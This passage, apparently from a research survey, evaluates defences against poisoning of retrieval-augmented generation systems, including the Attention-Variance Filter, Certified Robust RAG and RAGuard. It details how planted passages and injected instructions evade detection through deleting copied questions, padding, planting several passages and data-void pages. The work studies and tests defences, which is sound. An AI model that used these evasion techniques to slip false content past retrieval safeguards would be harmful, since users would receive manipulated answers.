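Three of the 72 win rates are below one half. The lowest, 0.41, is for PoisonedRAG-style passages on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1, counting five tokens per passage. The others are 0.47, for the same attack on multiple-choice questions with the DeepSeek model, and 0.48, for injected instructions on Natural Questions with Mistral.

The lowest figure comes from only about 54 games, because the attack succeeded on about 11 of the 100 queries in each of the five runs. The runs used different random seeds but repeated many of the same queries, so the games were not fully independent. Even if they had been, a defender tossing a coin would do this badly about one time in nine. The result is poor evidence that the defender was systematically wrong, but it does show that the signal was weak in this setting.

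One reason is that attention is often uneven in clean sets for Natural Questions. Their variance exceeds the filter's threshold of 26.2 about 36% of the time, compared with 10% for the multiple-choice questions. In an uneven set, a planted passage can lower the variance by taking attention from a dominant benign passage.

The win rate also depends on α, the number of tokens counted per passage. On Natural Questions, injected instructions averaged 150 characters and benign passages 191, so counting every token put the instructions at a disadvantage. When the defender counted only five tokens per passage, the win rate with Mistral rose from 0.48 to 0.79. For PoisonedRAG-style passages, which averaged 369 characters partly because each contained its text twice, counting all tokens instead raised the win rate, from 0.41 to 0.63 with Llama 3.1 and from 0.47 to 0.80 with the DeepSeek model. A real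 defender has to choose α without knowing which attack to expect.

### Counting only the attacks that worked

These win rates cover only attacks that had already produced the target answer in an undefended system, a restriction that the formal game lacks. The difference can be large. Suppose an attack succeeds on 30% of queries, and the defender wins 78% of those games but can only toss a coin on the rest. The win rate over all games is then

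$$0.3\times 0.78+0.7\times 0.5=0.584,$$

and the advantage falls from 0.28 to 0.084. More generally, if a is the attack success rate and w is the win rate on successful attacks, this assumption gives

$$\mathrm{Adv}=a\left(w-\tfrac12\right)\quad\text{for } w\ge\tfrac12.$$

A success rate of 30% is realistic, since the average over the 24 combinations of model, question set and attack was 27%. Assuming a coin toss on failed attacks is probably too pessimistic, because Ren and colleagues found that their attention-based detector could still recognise them, though less reliably than successful ones. Choudhary and colleagues give no win rate for failed attacks, so 0.584 is only an illustration.

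The win rate on successful attacks is the right one for judging whether controlling the response leaves a detectable trace, but it depends on what counts as success. Choudhary and colleagues count any response that contains the target answer, even one that mentions the target only to reject it.

In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured how much this can matter. For each of 100 HotpotQA questions, they gave Llama 3 8B five passages, one of which was a PoisonedRAG passage. The target appeared in 60 answers, but a second language model, acting as judge, found that only 35 endorsed it and was uncertain about another nine.

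The target answer can also appear without an attack. When Dahal and Xiong told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence, the number of answers to clean sets that contained the target fell by 13, so at least 13 of the 100 answers given without this warning must have contained it. If the model would have given the target answer anyway, the planted passage may have had no influence for a defender to detect.

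Dahal and Xiong call a target answer newly induced if it appears with the poisoned set but not with the clean one. Restricting the win rate to newly induced answers that endorse the target would make it a better measure of control. It might also raise the win rate, because cases where the attack had no control over the answer should pull it towards one half. The number of such cases among Choudhary and colleagues' games is unknown, and they did not publish win rates for HotpotQA.

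### The Attention-Variance Filter

For deployed systems, which have no clean twin, Choudhary and colleagues built the Attention-Variance Filter (AV Filter). It takes a retrieved set, an assumed corruption fraction ε and a threshold δ, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on the set, compute each passage's share of attention (its NPAS), and reorder the passages by that share. This reduces the effect of position.
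2. Run the model on the reordered set and compute the shares and their variance.
3. If the variance is at most δ, keep all the remaining passages and stop.
4. Otherwise, remove the passage with the largest share.
5. Return to step 2, unless the filter has already removed as many passages as ε allows.

The model then answers from the passages that remain. With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the filter can remove only one passage. This cap limits the harm from a false positive, but it requires the operator to guess how many passages an attacker might plant. The filter needs two or three runs of the model, including the one that produces the answer.

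The threshold of 26.2 is the mean of the clean variances plus one standard deviation. If those variances were normally distributed, about 16% of clean sets would exceed it, but the filter removed a passage from 24% of clean sets with the same model (Llama 2) and questions (RealtimeQA). Setting a threshold this way doesn't guarantee a particular false-positive rate because, depending on the distribution, up to half of all values can lie at or above the mean plus one standard deviation. An operator who wants to flag at most 5% of clean sets should use the 95th percentile of the clean variances, computed after the same reordering step.

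Choudhary and colleagues accepted a fairly high false-positive rate because they consider keeping a poisoned passage worse than dropping a benign one. A higher threshold δ would not have helped much. Averaged over Mistral and Llama 2 on the three question sets, the false-positive rate was 33% at δ = 10, 24% at δ = 26.2 and 17% at δ = 40. Clean sets are evidently often uneven enough to reach a variance of 40, which would require a single passage to receive 29% of the attention if the others shared the rest equally.

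### How often the filter removes the right passage

With the same two models, the filter removed the poisoned passage in 86% of the attacks that had succeeded without a defence. The rate ranged from 47%, for PoisonedRAG-style passages on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2, to 100% in several settings with injected instructions.

The false-positive rate of 24% is the share of clean sets from which the filter removed a passage. Because it removed at most one passage from each set of ten, it dropped about 2.4% of the benign passages across all clean sets. The 24% is therefore not directly comparable with a per-passage rate. A detector that flags 3% of clean passages would flag at least one passage in about 26% of clean sets of ten, if its errors were independent.

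These rates also give an estimate of how much the defender loses without the clean twin. A detector that examines one set at a time can play the game with a win rate of ½ + ½(t − f), where t is its detection rate and f its false-positive rate. When all tokens count, t is at least 0.855 and f is 0.237, so the win rate is at least 81%. The defender who compared both sets won 83% of games with the same models, attacks and questions. The twin therefore seems to have added little, unless clean sets are more uneven for the queries on which attacks succeed, which would raise f and lower the filter's win rate for those queries.

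### Accuracy and attack success

Removing the poisoned passage is useful only if the system then answers correctly. Choudhary and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on clean sets and robust accuracy, the share of queries answered correctly under attack. They added GPT-4o to the four open models and used Mistral to compute attention scores for it. For comparison, they ran the keyword version of Xiang and colleagues' Certified Robust RAG, in which the model answers from each passage separately and then uses only the keywords that recur. The averages below cover all five models, both attacks and the three question sets.

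| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 42.4% | 26.4% |
| AV Filter, counting all tokens | 58.5% | 54.7% | 7.0% |
| Certified Robust RAG, keyword version | 55.3% | 53.5% | 4.0% |

Both defences prevent most of the attacks and have nearly the same robust accuracy. The keyword version prevents more attacks, while the AV Filter preserves more clean accuracy.

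Choudhary and colleagues' summary is more favourable to the AV Filter, with average attack success rates of 5.84% for the filter and 3.97% for the keyword version. The filter's figure matches their published results, to within rounding, only if one picks the best of the three values of α separately for each model, question set and attack, which a defender can't do before an attack. With α fixed in advance, the filter's average is 8.3% for five tokens, 7.1% for ten and 7.0% for all. The keyword version's advantage in attack success is therefore larger than the published averages suggest. By Choudhary and colleagues' count, the keyword version had the lower attack success rate in 23 of the 30 combinations, but also the lower robust accuracy in 17.

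The filter can also make an attack slightly more successful. With the DeepSeek model on RealtimeQA, PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 17.0% of queries without a defence and 20.3% with the filter counting five tokens. As with the perplexity filter, removing a benign passage leaves less evidence against the falsehood. This effect can be seen in the attack success rate over all queries, but not in a removal rate measured only on attacks that had already succeeded.

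Dahal and Xiong found a clearer case when they adapted the keyword defence. On HotpotQA, with one poisoned passage in five, their version removed the target from 15 answers and introduced it into 15 others, so the total did not change. On these two-passage questions, the planted passage may be the only one that produces an answer.

Choudhary and colleagues' results on HotpotQA also favour the AV Filter, but only for some values of α. When the filter counted five or ten tokens, its attack success rate was lower than the keyword version's in all six combinations of model and attack. When it counted all tokens, its rate was lower in only three, and against injected instructions with Llama 2 it was 44%, compared with 25% for the keyword version. The keyword version had higher robust accuracy in four of the six combinations, whichever α the filter used.

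Choudhary and colleagues also measured lower clean accuracy for the keyword version than Xiang and colleagues had originally reported (56% against 71% on RealtimeQA with Mistral). Different rules for keeping keywords may explain some of the gap. Xiang and colleagues require fewer appearances of a keyword when few passages produce an answer, whereas Choudhary and colleagues describe a fixed requirement with a fallback to all keywords.

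For multiple-choice questions, Xiang and colleagues recommend the version of Certified Robust RAG that counts votes, which had a clean accuracy of 81% with Mistral. Choudhary and colleagues used the keyword version for these questions too, and measured 58%. The AV Filter scored 76% on them when it counted all tokens, which is higher than the keyword version's score but lower than the voting version's.

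Choudhary and colleagues also tested the filter against three attacks beyond the two used in the game, on Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-4o. With all tokens counted, the filter reduced the attacks' average success rate from 27% to 6%. The main exception was CorruptRAG, which presents its false claim as newer information that corrects the old. Against Llama 2 on RealtimeQA, CorruptRAG still succeeded on 39% of queries, down from 63%. Attacks designed to evade the filter succeeded on up to 35% of the queries tried.

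### Using both defences together

The AV Filter can remove a passage before Certified Robust RAG processes the rest. The keyword step then limits the influence of any poison that the filter missed. Choudhary and colleagues tested the combination on three models, three question sets and two attacks:

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword version alone | 56.3% | 7.5% |
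| AV Filter alone | 60.9% | 5.9% |
| Both | 58.7% | 1.2% |

The combination had the lowest average attack success rate, but its robust accuracy was lower than that of the filter alone. Most of the loss was on multiple-choice questions. With Mistral and injected instructions, for example, 79% of answers were correct with the filter alone and 58% with the combination. Choudhary and colleagues write that the combination beat the keyword version in all 18 settings, though the published robust accuracies are equal in four of them.

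The keyword version's rate of 7.5% here is also hard to reconcile with the 4.0% in the main comparison. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, whose published rates are 6% to 17% in this test and 1% to 4% in the main one. The combination's low attack success rate is still convincing, because it was 3% or less in every setting.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a system answers 10,000 queries, ten of them with a poisoned passage that would produce the target answer without a filter. At the measured rates, the AV Filter removes about nine of the ten poisoned passages. It also removes a benign passage for about 24% of the other 9,990 queries, or 2,400. An investigator who checked every removal would look at roughly 280 benign passages for each poisoned one.

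Bayes' rule shows why. If t is the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{odds of poison after a flag}=\frac{t}{f}\times\text{odds of poison before it}.$$

For the AV Filter, t/f is 0.86/0.24, or about 3.6. The odds before a flag are 1 to 999, so the odds after it are about 1 to 280. The false-positive rate would have to fall below 0.1% for half of the flags to be correct at the same detection rate.

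Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects network break-ins. In the paper's example, a small site has a million log entries a day, about 20 of them caused by intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be correct, even software that caught every intrusion could flag only about one in 100,000 innocent entries. Axelsson expected staff to learn to ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

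The same problem affects newer detectors with good summary scores. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.879, yet it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks. The AV Filter would raise about 14 at that prevalence. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which tests detectors of injected instructions, 89% of one detector's flags were correct when one input in ten was an attack, but only 7% were correct when one in 1,000 was. Those figures imply a t/f of about 75, which is some twenty times that of the AV Filter but still too low to make the detector a good alarm for rare attacks.

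The rate of poisoning in practice is uncertain. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for instructions aimed at language models and confirmed them on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The count includes only text that matched known patterns and leaves out false claims. Attackers also choose pages that a retriever will return for particular queries, so a share of pages cannot be converted directly into a share of queries. An operator should calculate the number of false alarms for a range of poisoning rates rather than a single guess.

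### Why a poor alarm can still be a useful filter

A false alarm takes up an investigator's time. When the AV Filter removes a benign passage, the model still has nine others, and if several of them support the correct answer, the model's answer usually doesn't change.

The measured loss of accuracy per removal is small but not zero. For Mistral and Llama 2, clean accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points on average when the filter counted all tokens and removed a passage from 24% of clean sets. If the removals caused the whole drop, about one in five mistaken removals lost a correct answer, but reordering the passages may have caused some of the drop.

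The filter can reduce clean accuracy more when fewer passages support the answer. With Wikipedia as the database and five tokens counted, Mistral's clean accuracy fell from 51% to 40% on HotpotQA and from 59% to 43% on Natural Questions. With all tokens counted, the published accuracies for Mistral and Llama 2 are identical to those without a defence, which is surprising because the filter changes the model's input.

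Even a small loss of accuracy can outweigh the benefit of a filter when attacks are rare. In the example with 10,000 queries, a loss of 5.2 points means about 520 fewer correct answers, while the filter prevents at most nine attacks. To justify using it, the operator would have to consider each attack at least 60 times as harmful as an ordinary lost answer. That could be reasonable if the target answer is a fraudulent bank account number or a dangerous dose of a medicine, but hardly for trivia. Based on the averages for all five models, the filter's accuracy gains offset its losses only when about a quarter of all queries are under attack.

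*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) similarly argues that, when checking suspicious calls, more false alarms can be acceptable if they trigger a callback before a large transfer than if they block routine calls. It also recommends limiting such checks to high-value decisions, where attacks are likely to make up a larger share of cases. A RAG system's operator could likewise run the AV Filter only on queries where a wrong answer would do serious harm.

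A flag could also trigger a slower automatic test instead of removal. For instance, the system could answer the query from each passage separately and remove the suspected passage only if its answer disagreed with most of the others. In the example, about 2,400 queries would need the extra computation, but nobody would have to read the passages.

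## Checking that the defender detects control and not a flaw in the test set

Choudhary and colleagues' defender won 78% of games in which the planted passage had produced the target answer. This result is evidence of a trade-off between control and stealth only if the defender was detecting control. If every planted passage in a test began with the same phrase, a defender could win every game by searching for that phrase, even if passages without it could control the answer just as well and leave no trace.

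Such a phrase would be a construction cue, a feature that comes from how somebody wrote the poison and not from its effect on the answer. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Pushkal Kumar and Arvin Sahaym studied two of these cues and found at least one of them, or a closely related cue, in most published tests of RAG defences.

### Two measurements of a poison set

Both measurements need only the poisoned passages, the target questions and the clean database, so a tester can make them before running any detector.

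- Containment is the share of poisoned passages that include the target question word for word, ignoring capitals, punctuation and spacing.
- Length overlap is the share of poisoned passages whose word count lies between the 5th and 95th percentiles for the clean database.

PoisonedRAG's passages have a containment of 1.00 because the attack puts the target question in front of each generated passage to get it retrieved. The software that Zou and colleagues released adds the question, but their data files store only the generated part. Two teams can therefore both report a test on PoisonedRAG when one used passages with a containment of 1.00 and the other used passages with 0.00.

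Length overlap depends on the database. Kumar and Sahaym used Natural Questions, medical abstracts, financial reports and legal contracts. For PoisonedRAG passages, the overlap was 1.00 on Natural Questions, 0.91 on the financial reports and 0.00 on the other two. They had divided the contracts into pieces of exactly 150 words, so a passage of any other length stood out. On the medical abstracts, a detector that only counted words caught all the poison with no false alarms.

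A high overlap doesn't rule out a length cue. Most clean passages in Natural Questions have between 8 and 195 words, and nearly all poisoned passages have between 30 and 45. Every poisoned passage is within the normal range, but word count alone still separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81.

### Deleting the copied question

In their main experiment, Kumar and Sahaym took PoisonedRAG's published passages for Natural Questions and deleted only the question at the front of each. They then ran several filters on both versions. The table gives each filter's miss rate (the share of retrieved poisoned passages it lets through) and its false-positive rate on clean passages.

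| Filter | Missed, with question | False positives | Missed, without question | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search for the question | 0.0% | 2.5% | 88.2% | 2.3% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering stage | 0.0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

The AUROC of RAGuard, the filter by Cheng and colleagues that compares the two parts of a text, fell from 0.953 to 0.758 without the copied question. The passages made the same false claims in both versions, so most of RAGuard's success on the originals came from the copied question. The text search is even clearer evidence of the flaw, because it does not check the answer and still beat RAGuard on both miss rate and false positives when the question was present.

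Deleting the copied question weakened the attack only slightly in this experiment. The retriever still returned 93% of the planted passages for their target questions, compared with 99% before. But the database had only 24,295 documents. When Kumar and Sahaym used the best clean passages from the full database of 2.68 million, the five retrieved passages included an average of 4.8 planted ones with the question and 2.4 without it. The copied question therefore helps the attack in a large database, though an attacker might match the target question equally well with different words.

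Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, found the same weakness in a three-stage defence that screens each document's wording, ranks the retrieved documents by trust, and compares answers from three language models. Against ordinary PoisonedRAG passages on Natural Questions, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 1%. They then left the copied question out of the poisoned documents and changed the formatting. The first stage missed all 500 documents, and the attack succeeded on 62% of queries with the defence and 56% without it. The undefended rate was down from 79%, presumably because the retriever returned fewer of the altered documents.

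Evading a filter in this way is also poor evidence of stealth. RAGuard missed 76% of the passages without the question, but TrustRAG's clustering stage missed only 7% of them. That stage looks for groups of similar texts, and PoisonedRAG plants five passages per query. This grouping is another kind of construction cue, which an attack with only one planted passage doesn't have.

### Ranking passages and deciding about them

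The earlier padding experiment showed that a detector can rank documents well and still miss nearly all the poison at its own threshold. Kumar and Sahaym found an even clearer case when they padded the medical documents with invented words instead of shuffled ones. Before the padding, their detector caught every poisoned document. Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.999, but it missed 97% of the poison at its usual threshold. With the threshold reset to flag 5% of clean documents, it missed none. The poisoned documents still scored higher than the clean ones, but the padding had lowered nearly all the poisoned documents' scores below the old threshold.

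The detector had learned to treat short documents as poisoned, so padding made poisoned documents look safe. When the padding was shuffled words, the full detector missed almost 99% of them, while a version trained without document length missed only 3%. A different type of model, trained on the same features as the full detector, missed none. The documents therefore contained enough evidence to detect the poison, and the failure came from how this detector used length.

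Padding can also mislead the tester. With ordinary sentences as padding, the perplexity filter missed 36% of the poison and RAGuard missed 52%, but neither missed any when the padding was shuffled words of the same total length. The ordinary sentences had hidden the poison by making the whole document more fluent. Without the second type of padding, a tester could wrongly conclude that both defenses depend on length. TrustRAG's clustering stage, by contrast, went from missing none to missing about 80% with either type of padding.

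Resetting a detector's threshold can't help if its scores don't separate poisoned documents from clean ones. When the poisoned documents were of normal length and didn't copy the question, Kumar and Sahaym's detector had an AUROC of 0.503, about as good as guessing. Only 18% of those documents were still retrievable for their target questions, so this attack would usually have failed even without a detector. A stronger version started from real medical documents and altered only the target fact. The retriever returned 96% of these, and the detector missed them all.

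The defender in the distinguishing game compares two scores and doesn't use a threshold, so the game can expose a ranking failure but not a badly chosen threshold.

### Cues in published evaluations

The 21 published evaluations that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed used these kinds of poison:

| Poison in the evaluation | Evaluations |
|---|---|
| Contains the target question word for word | 8 |
| Has a length or repetition cue instead | 5 |
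| Has neither | 2 |
| Published details don't settle it | 6 |

The survey marks only ten evaluations with a plain "no", so two of the 12 that gave no false-positive rate for the threshold in use must be borderline cases. One borderline entry is Xiang and colleagues' Certified Robust RAG, which limits the influence of passages instead of flagging them. Three evaluations did test poison without the copied question, but they reported only attack success, not a false-positive rate.

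The survey also weakens one of the better results for attention-based detection. Ren and colleagues' D-SCAN had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.93 on questions that need several documents. In the released data, every clean document has 100 words and the poisoned ones have roughly 119 to 162. Word count alone gives an AUROC of 0.999 on this data. D-SCAN divides attention by document length, so it doesn't simply count words, but we can't tell from these results how well it would work if the lengths matched.

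### Repeated text in the attention experiments

The survey covers Choudhary and colleagues' work, but Kumar and Sahaym did not rerun the AV Filter. The main PoisonedRAG-style passages in that work almost never contain the question (containment 0.002). The cue to how they were constructed is their doubled text, which makes them about twice as long as benign passages.

The planted passage's extra length could let the defender win games even if the passage had no control over the answer. If attention were spread evenly over characters, the planted passage's 18% share would give a variance of about 8, compared with 0 for a clean set of equally long passages. The defender would pick the poisoned set every time, even though this variance is too low to trigger the AV Filter, which has a threshold of 26.2.

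The published win rates are consistent with this concern. The defender won 82% of games against these passages when counting all tokens and 67% when counting only five per passage, averaged over the four models and three question sets. Repetition may have affected even the lower figure.

Injected instructions partly test whether the defender detects control or a flaw in the test set. Choudhary and colleagues report no repetition in these instructions, which were no longer than benign passages, and the defender won 86% of games against them when counting five tokens. The defender can therefore win without repetition. However, each instruction quotes the target question word for word, which might attract attention whether or not the model obeys the instruction. Both attacks in the game thus contain a cue that comes from how they were constructed.

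The three other attacks on which Choudhary and colleagues tested the filter also have no reported repetition. Paradox and the Misinformation Attack use natural-looking false passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced the third, CorruptRAG, for attackers who can plant only one text per query. These attacks have no win rates, but they do have attack success rates with the AV Filter. The averages below cover Mistral, Llama 2 and GPT-4o on three question sets. The last column is for the reranker defence with ColBERTv2.

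| Attack | No defence | AV Filter, five tokens | AV Filter, all tokens | Most relevant passage removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG-style, text repeated | 18.9% | 8.6% | 6.8% | 7.1% |
| Injected instructions | 43.6% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| Paradox | 35.2% | 9.2% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Misinformation Attack | 20.6% | 7.4% | 2.9% | not tested |
| CorruptRAG | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.7% | not tested |

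When it counted five tokens, the filter prevented about three quarters of the successful Paradox attacks and nearly two thirds of the Misinformation Attacks, but only about half of the attacks with repeated text. This is good evidence that the filter works without repetition. Its better results with all tokens counted are harder to interpret because Choudhary and colleagues don't give the lengths of these passages. The filter did worst against CorruptRAG, whose published design includes the target question, so a copied question doesn't guarantee detection through attention.

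The defender may also sometimes be detecting how directly a passage answers the question rather than its control over the model's answer. An attacker writes a passage specifically to answer one question, while most retrieved passages only touch on it. The reranker doesn't use the model's answer, yet removing its top choice worked about as well as the AV Filter against the PoisonedRAG-style passages, and better against injected instructions. Paradox is the best evidence against this explanation, because the AV Filter did better there than the reranker, even though the reranker's rule removes a passage from every set.

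Adding an honest passage written in the same way to the clean side would test this. For the question about the Sagrada Familia, the arbiter could have the same language model write a passage stating that five towers are finished, matching the attacker's passage in length and repetition. Both sets would then contain a new passage that answers the question directly. If the defender still won, neither length, repetition nor directness could explain the result. Choudhary and colleagues did not run this comparison.

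Repetition could also be part of how the attack controls the answer, so a tester who removes it needs to measure attack success again. If the attack still works but the defender can no longer win, repetition was only a cue left by how the passages were constructed. If both success and detection fall, the repetition may have helped the passage control the answer, which would fit the proposed trade-off. If the defender still wins against the attacks that succeed, detection doesn't depend on repetition.

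### Limits of Kumar and Sahaym's study

The study covers four databases of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, with one retriever and 40 evaluation questions for each. Three of the databases use poison that Kumar and Sahaym generated from published templates. They had to re-implement most of the filters, including RAGuard. Re-implementation can change results considerably, since an error in their earlier version of another filter made it appear to block most clean documents.

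The two measurements are poor at predicting how a particular filter's miss rate will change. In 40 of 90 combinations of database, attack and filter, the miss rate did not change in the predicted direction, compared with about 45 expected from random guessing. Kumar and Sahaym claim only that the measurements predict which databases will make detection look nearly perfect, and they base this claim on four observations. The RAGuard result doesn't depend on this claim, because it comes from deleting the question and rerunning the filter.

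The study also provides little evidence about control. Kumar and Sahaym count an attack as successful if the poison reaches the model, whether or not it changes the answer. They measured effects on answers only in a side experiment with one small model and unaltered poison. Their results show that several filters depend on construction cues, but they don't show how often poison without those cues would change an answer.

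### A checklist for a fair trial of stealth

1. Publish the poisoned passages exactly as inserted, with their containment, lengths and any repetition.
2. Run a word count and a text search for the question as detectors. A defender that does no better than these has not shown that it detects control.
3. Remove each cue separately, then all of them together, and report the changes that made no difference. When padding passages, use more than one type of filler.
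4. After every change, measure retrieval and attack success again.
5. Add an honest new passage to the clean side, written by the same method as the poison.
6. Report the win rate for attacks that produced the target answer, with the number of games and the attack success rate.
7. For a filter, fix the threshold before the test and report both the miss rate and the false-positive rate at that threshold. Compare filters at equal false-positive rates.
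8. For a claim of stealth, include defenders designed with knowledge of the attack, and state the largest advantage that any of them achieved.

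## Conditions under which controlling passages stop standing out

A defender can do well in a fair trial and still fail in use, because most trials put one planted passage among several benign ones that agree with each other. In a real search, an attacker may plant six of the ten retrieved passages, or the correct answer may be on a page published this morning that nine older pages contradict. Choudhary and colleagues' argument rests on assumptions that exclude such cases. When an assumption fails, the planted passage may stop standing out, or an honest passage may stand out just as much.

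### Several poisoned passages

Choudhary and colleagues raised the share of planted passages from one in ten to four in ten on multiple-choice RealtimeQA questions. Four in ten is still a minority, as the assumptions require. With the AV Filter in place, PoisonedRAG-style passages succeeded on 32.67% of queries, compared with about 8% for one planted passage in the main experiments. The higher figure comes from one question set and one random seed, so it is only a rough guide to other settings.

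Dividing the attention explains much of the rise. Suppose m of the ten passages support the system's answer and split x% of the attention equally, while the others split the rest equally. The variance is then

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{(x-10m)^2}{m(10-m)}.$$

The table shows how much attention the supporting passages need before the variance reaches the filter's threshold of 26.2.

| Passages supporting the answer | Attention needed in total | Attention needed by each |
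|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 20.2% |
| 3 | 53.5% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 65.1% | 16.3% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 15.1% |
| 8 or more | Cannot reach it | Cannot reach it |

The filter tends to remove either the whole group or none of it. If four planted passages receive 17% each, the variance is about 33 and the filter removes one. If the remaining passages keep their relative shares, the variance then rises to 44, 59 and 69, so the filter removes the other three as well. At 15% each, the variance is only 17 and all four stay.

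The filter can remove all four planted passages only if the operator has also set the corruption fraction ε to at least 0.4. With ε = 0.1, it stops after one removal and leaves the other three. Raising ε to 0.4 doesn't change how many clean sets lose a passage, since the first removal depends only on the threshold, but a clean set can then lose up to four passages instead of one.

Once the attacker controls most of the set, the honest passages become the outliers. Suppose nine poisoned passages say that three central towers of the Sagrada Familia are finished and one honest passage says five. If the model answers 3, comparing that answer with the answers it gives from each passage alone does not reveal the attack, because most of those are also 3. If the model correctly answers 5, the comparison flags the set, and the AV Filter may remove the only honest passage because the model gave it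 too much attention.

The text of the passages cannot always show which ones an attacker planted. If six passages in a set give the answer 3 and four give 5, the attacker could have planted either group. The text is identical in both cases, so any method that uses only the text is wrong in one of them. Assuming that the attacker controls less than half of the set resolves the ambiguity, because the attacker then cannot have planted the six.

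That limit applies to finding the correct answer, and poisoning can still be detected beyond it. In the distinguishing game, the defender also sees the clean set. If all ten clean passages give the answer 5, a set divided between 3 and 5 must be the poisoned one, whether the attacker planted two passages or nine. This clue disappears only when the attacker replaces all ten, because one set then unanimously gives 3 and the other 5. A deployed defender has no clean set but can still notice the disagreement and warn the user, without knowing which answer is false.

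### A lone passage with the correct answer

The variance formula applies equally to benign passages. If only one benign passage contains the correct answer, it can receive as much attention as a poisoned one, and Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may then remove it.

Suppose that builders have finished the sixth central tower. One new article reports this, and the other nine articles in the retrieved set are older and give the number as five. The system follows the new article and correctly answers 6. The defences described so far would treat that article as follows:

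- The AV Filter removes it if it receives 28% of the attention and the others 8% each, because the variance is 36. The system then answers 5.
- The leave-one-out test finds that removing it changes the answer, which is the result expected of a planted passage.
- The comparison of single-passage answers finds nine 5s against the system's 6 and flags the set.
- A vote among the single-passage answers gives 5 by nine to one. No single planted passage could overturn that result, but the result is wrong.

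Now suppose that only five towers are finished and an attacker planted the same article. The retrieved text is the same, so each defence gives the same result as before, but this time the result is correct. Measuring influence identifies the passage that changed the answer in both cases, but it doesn't show whether that passage is a correction or a lie.

How often such a defence is right therefore depends on how common the two cases are. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 queries in 1,000 retrieve a lone genuine correction and 1 in 1,000 retrieves a lone planted passage. A defence that removes both kinds then discards five correct passages for every false one. Corrections should be rare for questions about ancient history, but for questions about current office-holders or prices, most pages are out of date for a while after every change.

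The defences also differ in how widely a correction must spread before they accept it. Choudhary and colleagues describe a keyword version of Certified Robust RAG that keeps a keyword if it appears in more answers than the number of passages that might be corrupted. If the operator allows for one corrupted passage, a second corrected article is enough to keep "6" under consideration. The AV Filter accepts two corrected articles if each receives 18% of the attention, since the variance is then 16. A majority vote needs six corrected articles. An operator who expects frequent changes in the facts therefore has a reason to avoid majority voting, even though it offers the strongest protection against a single false passage.

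The redundancy assumption requires only two supporting passages, which leaves little margin. In the table, a clean set with two supporting passages exceeds the threshold once they together receive just over 40% of the attention, and the filter then removes one of them. If the set also contains a planted passage that the filter missed, one honest passage remains against one false one. Choudhary and colleagues concede that no defence can settle such a split without outside information.

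The results with Wikipedia as the database suggest that some models depend more on a few passages than others do. When the filter counted five tokens per passage, Llama 2's clean accuracy fell from 36% to 27% on HotpotQA and from 46% to 34% on Natural Questions. GPT-4o's accuracy hardly changed, from 45.6% to 45.0% on HotpotQA and from 47.4% to 48.2% on Natural Questions. GPT-4o may have already known many of the answers, in which case losing the one useful passage would have mattered less.

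A defender who wants to keep genuine corrections needs information from outside the passages, such as a reliable publication date or the publisher's record. A date in the text is not enough because the attacker can write one. Attention-based detection can still catch an attack that resembles a correction. CorruptRAG's success rate against Llama 2 on RealtimeQA fell from 39% to 15% when the AV Filter counted five tokens per passage instead of all of them.

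### Questions that few pages address

For some queries, no other passage contradicts the planted one. *What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (2026) defines a data void as a query for which the index contains less than a threshold amount of authoritative, high-quality content. A page planted for such a query doesn't have to outweigh a majority, so the argument that a controlling passage will stand out no longer holds.

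*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a parent who asks whether a supplement called Ulvexa is safe for children. The name is made up, so the only page about it is the seller's. A retriever that must return ten passages fills the other nine places with pages about other supplements. The model relies on the seller's page because no other page answers the question.

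Detectors can fail in opposite ways when only one passage answers the question. The seller's page probably draws most of the attention, so the AV Filter flags it, but the filter would also flag an honest page that was the only source on an obscure village museum, which gives it too many false alarms on such questions. A defender who compares the answers produced from each passage alone, ignoring replies of "I don't know", finds only one answer in either case. That answer matches the system's, so the defender flags neither page.

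In the original distinguishing game, the clean set contains no page about Ulvexa, so a defender wins by choosing the set that answers the question. This makes the attack look easy to detect, but a parent reading the answer would have no second set to compare. If the arbiter also adds an honest new page to the clean set, each set contains exactly one page that answers the question, and measuring influence no longer helps the defender.

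Guerra and colleagues tested how often one page is enough. They devised 56 harmless topics with invented claims, such as that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red, and published one page about each. Twenty-five days later, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in neutral, excited and sceptical tones, which gave 504 answers.

Planted pages appeared in 31% of the answers overall. Pages left for search engines to discover unaided never appeared, while the remaining pages appeared in 42%. The retrieval condition therefore still applies when a planted page has no competition, because the system has to find the page.

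Guerra and colleagues counted an answer if it cited the page, used its content or merely listed it as a source, so these figures are not attack success rates. A stricter count from their results includes only the 109 answers (22% of the total) in which the system cited or used the page with no nearby warning or expression of doubt. The page appeared almost as often in answers to sceptically worded questions as in answers to neutral ones (28% compared with 31%), but warnings accompanied more of its uses after sceptical questions (41% compared with 16%).

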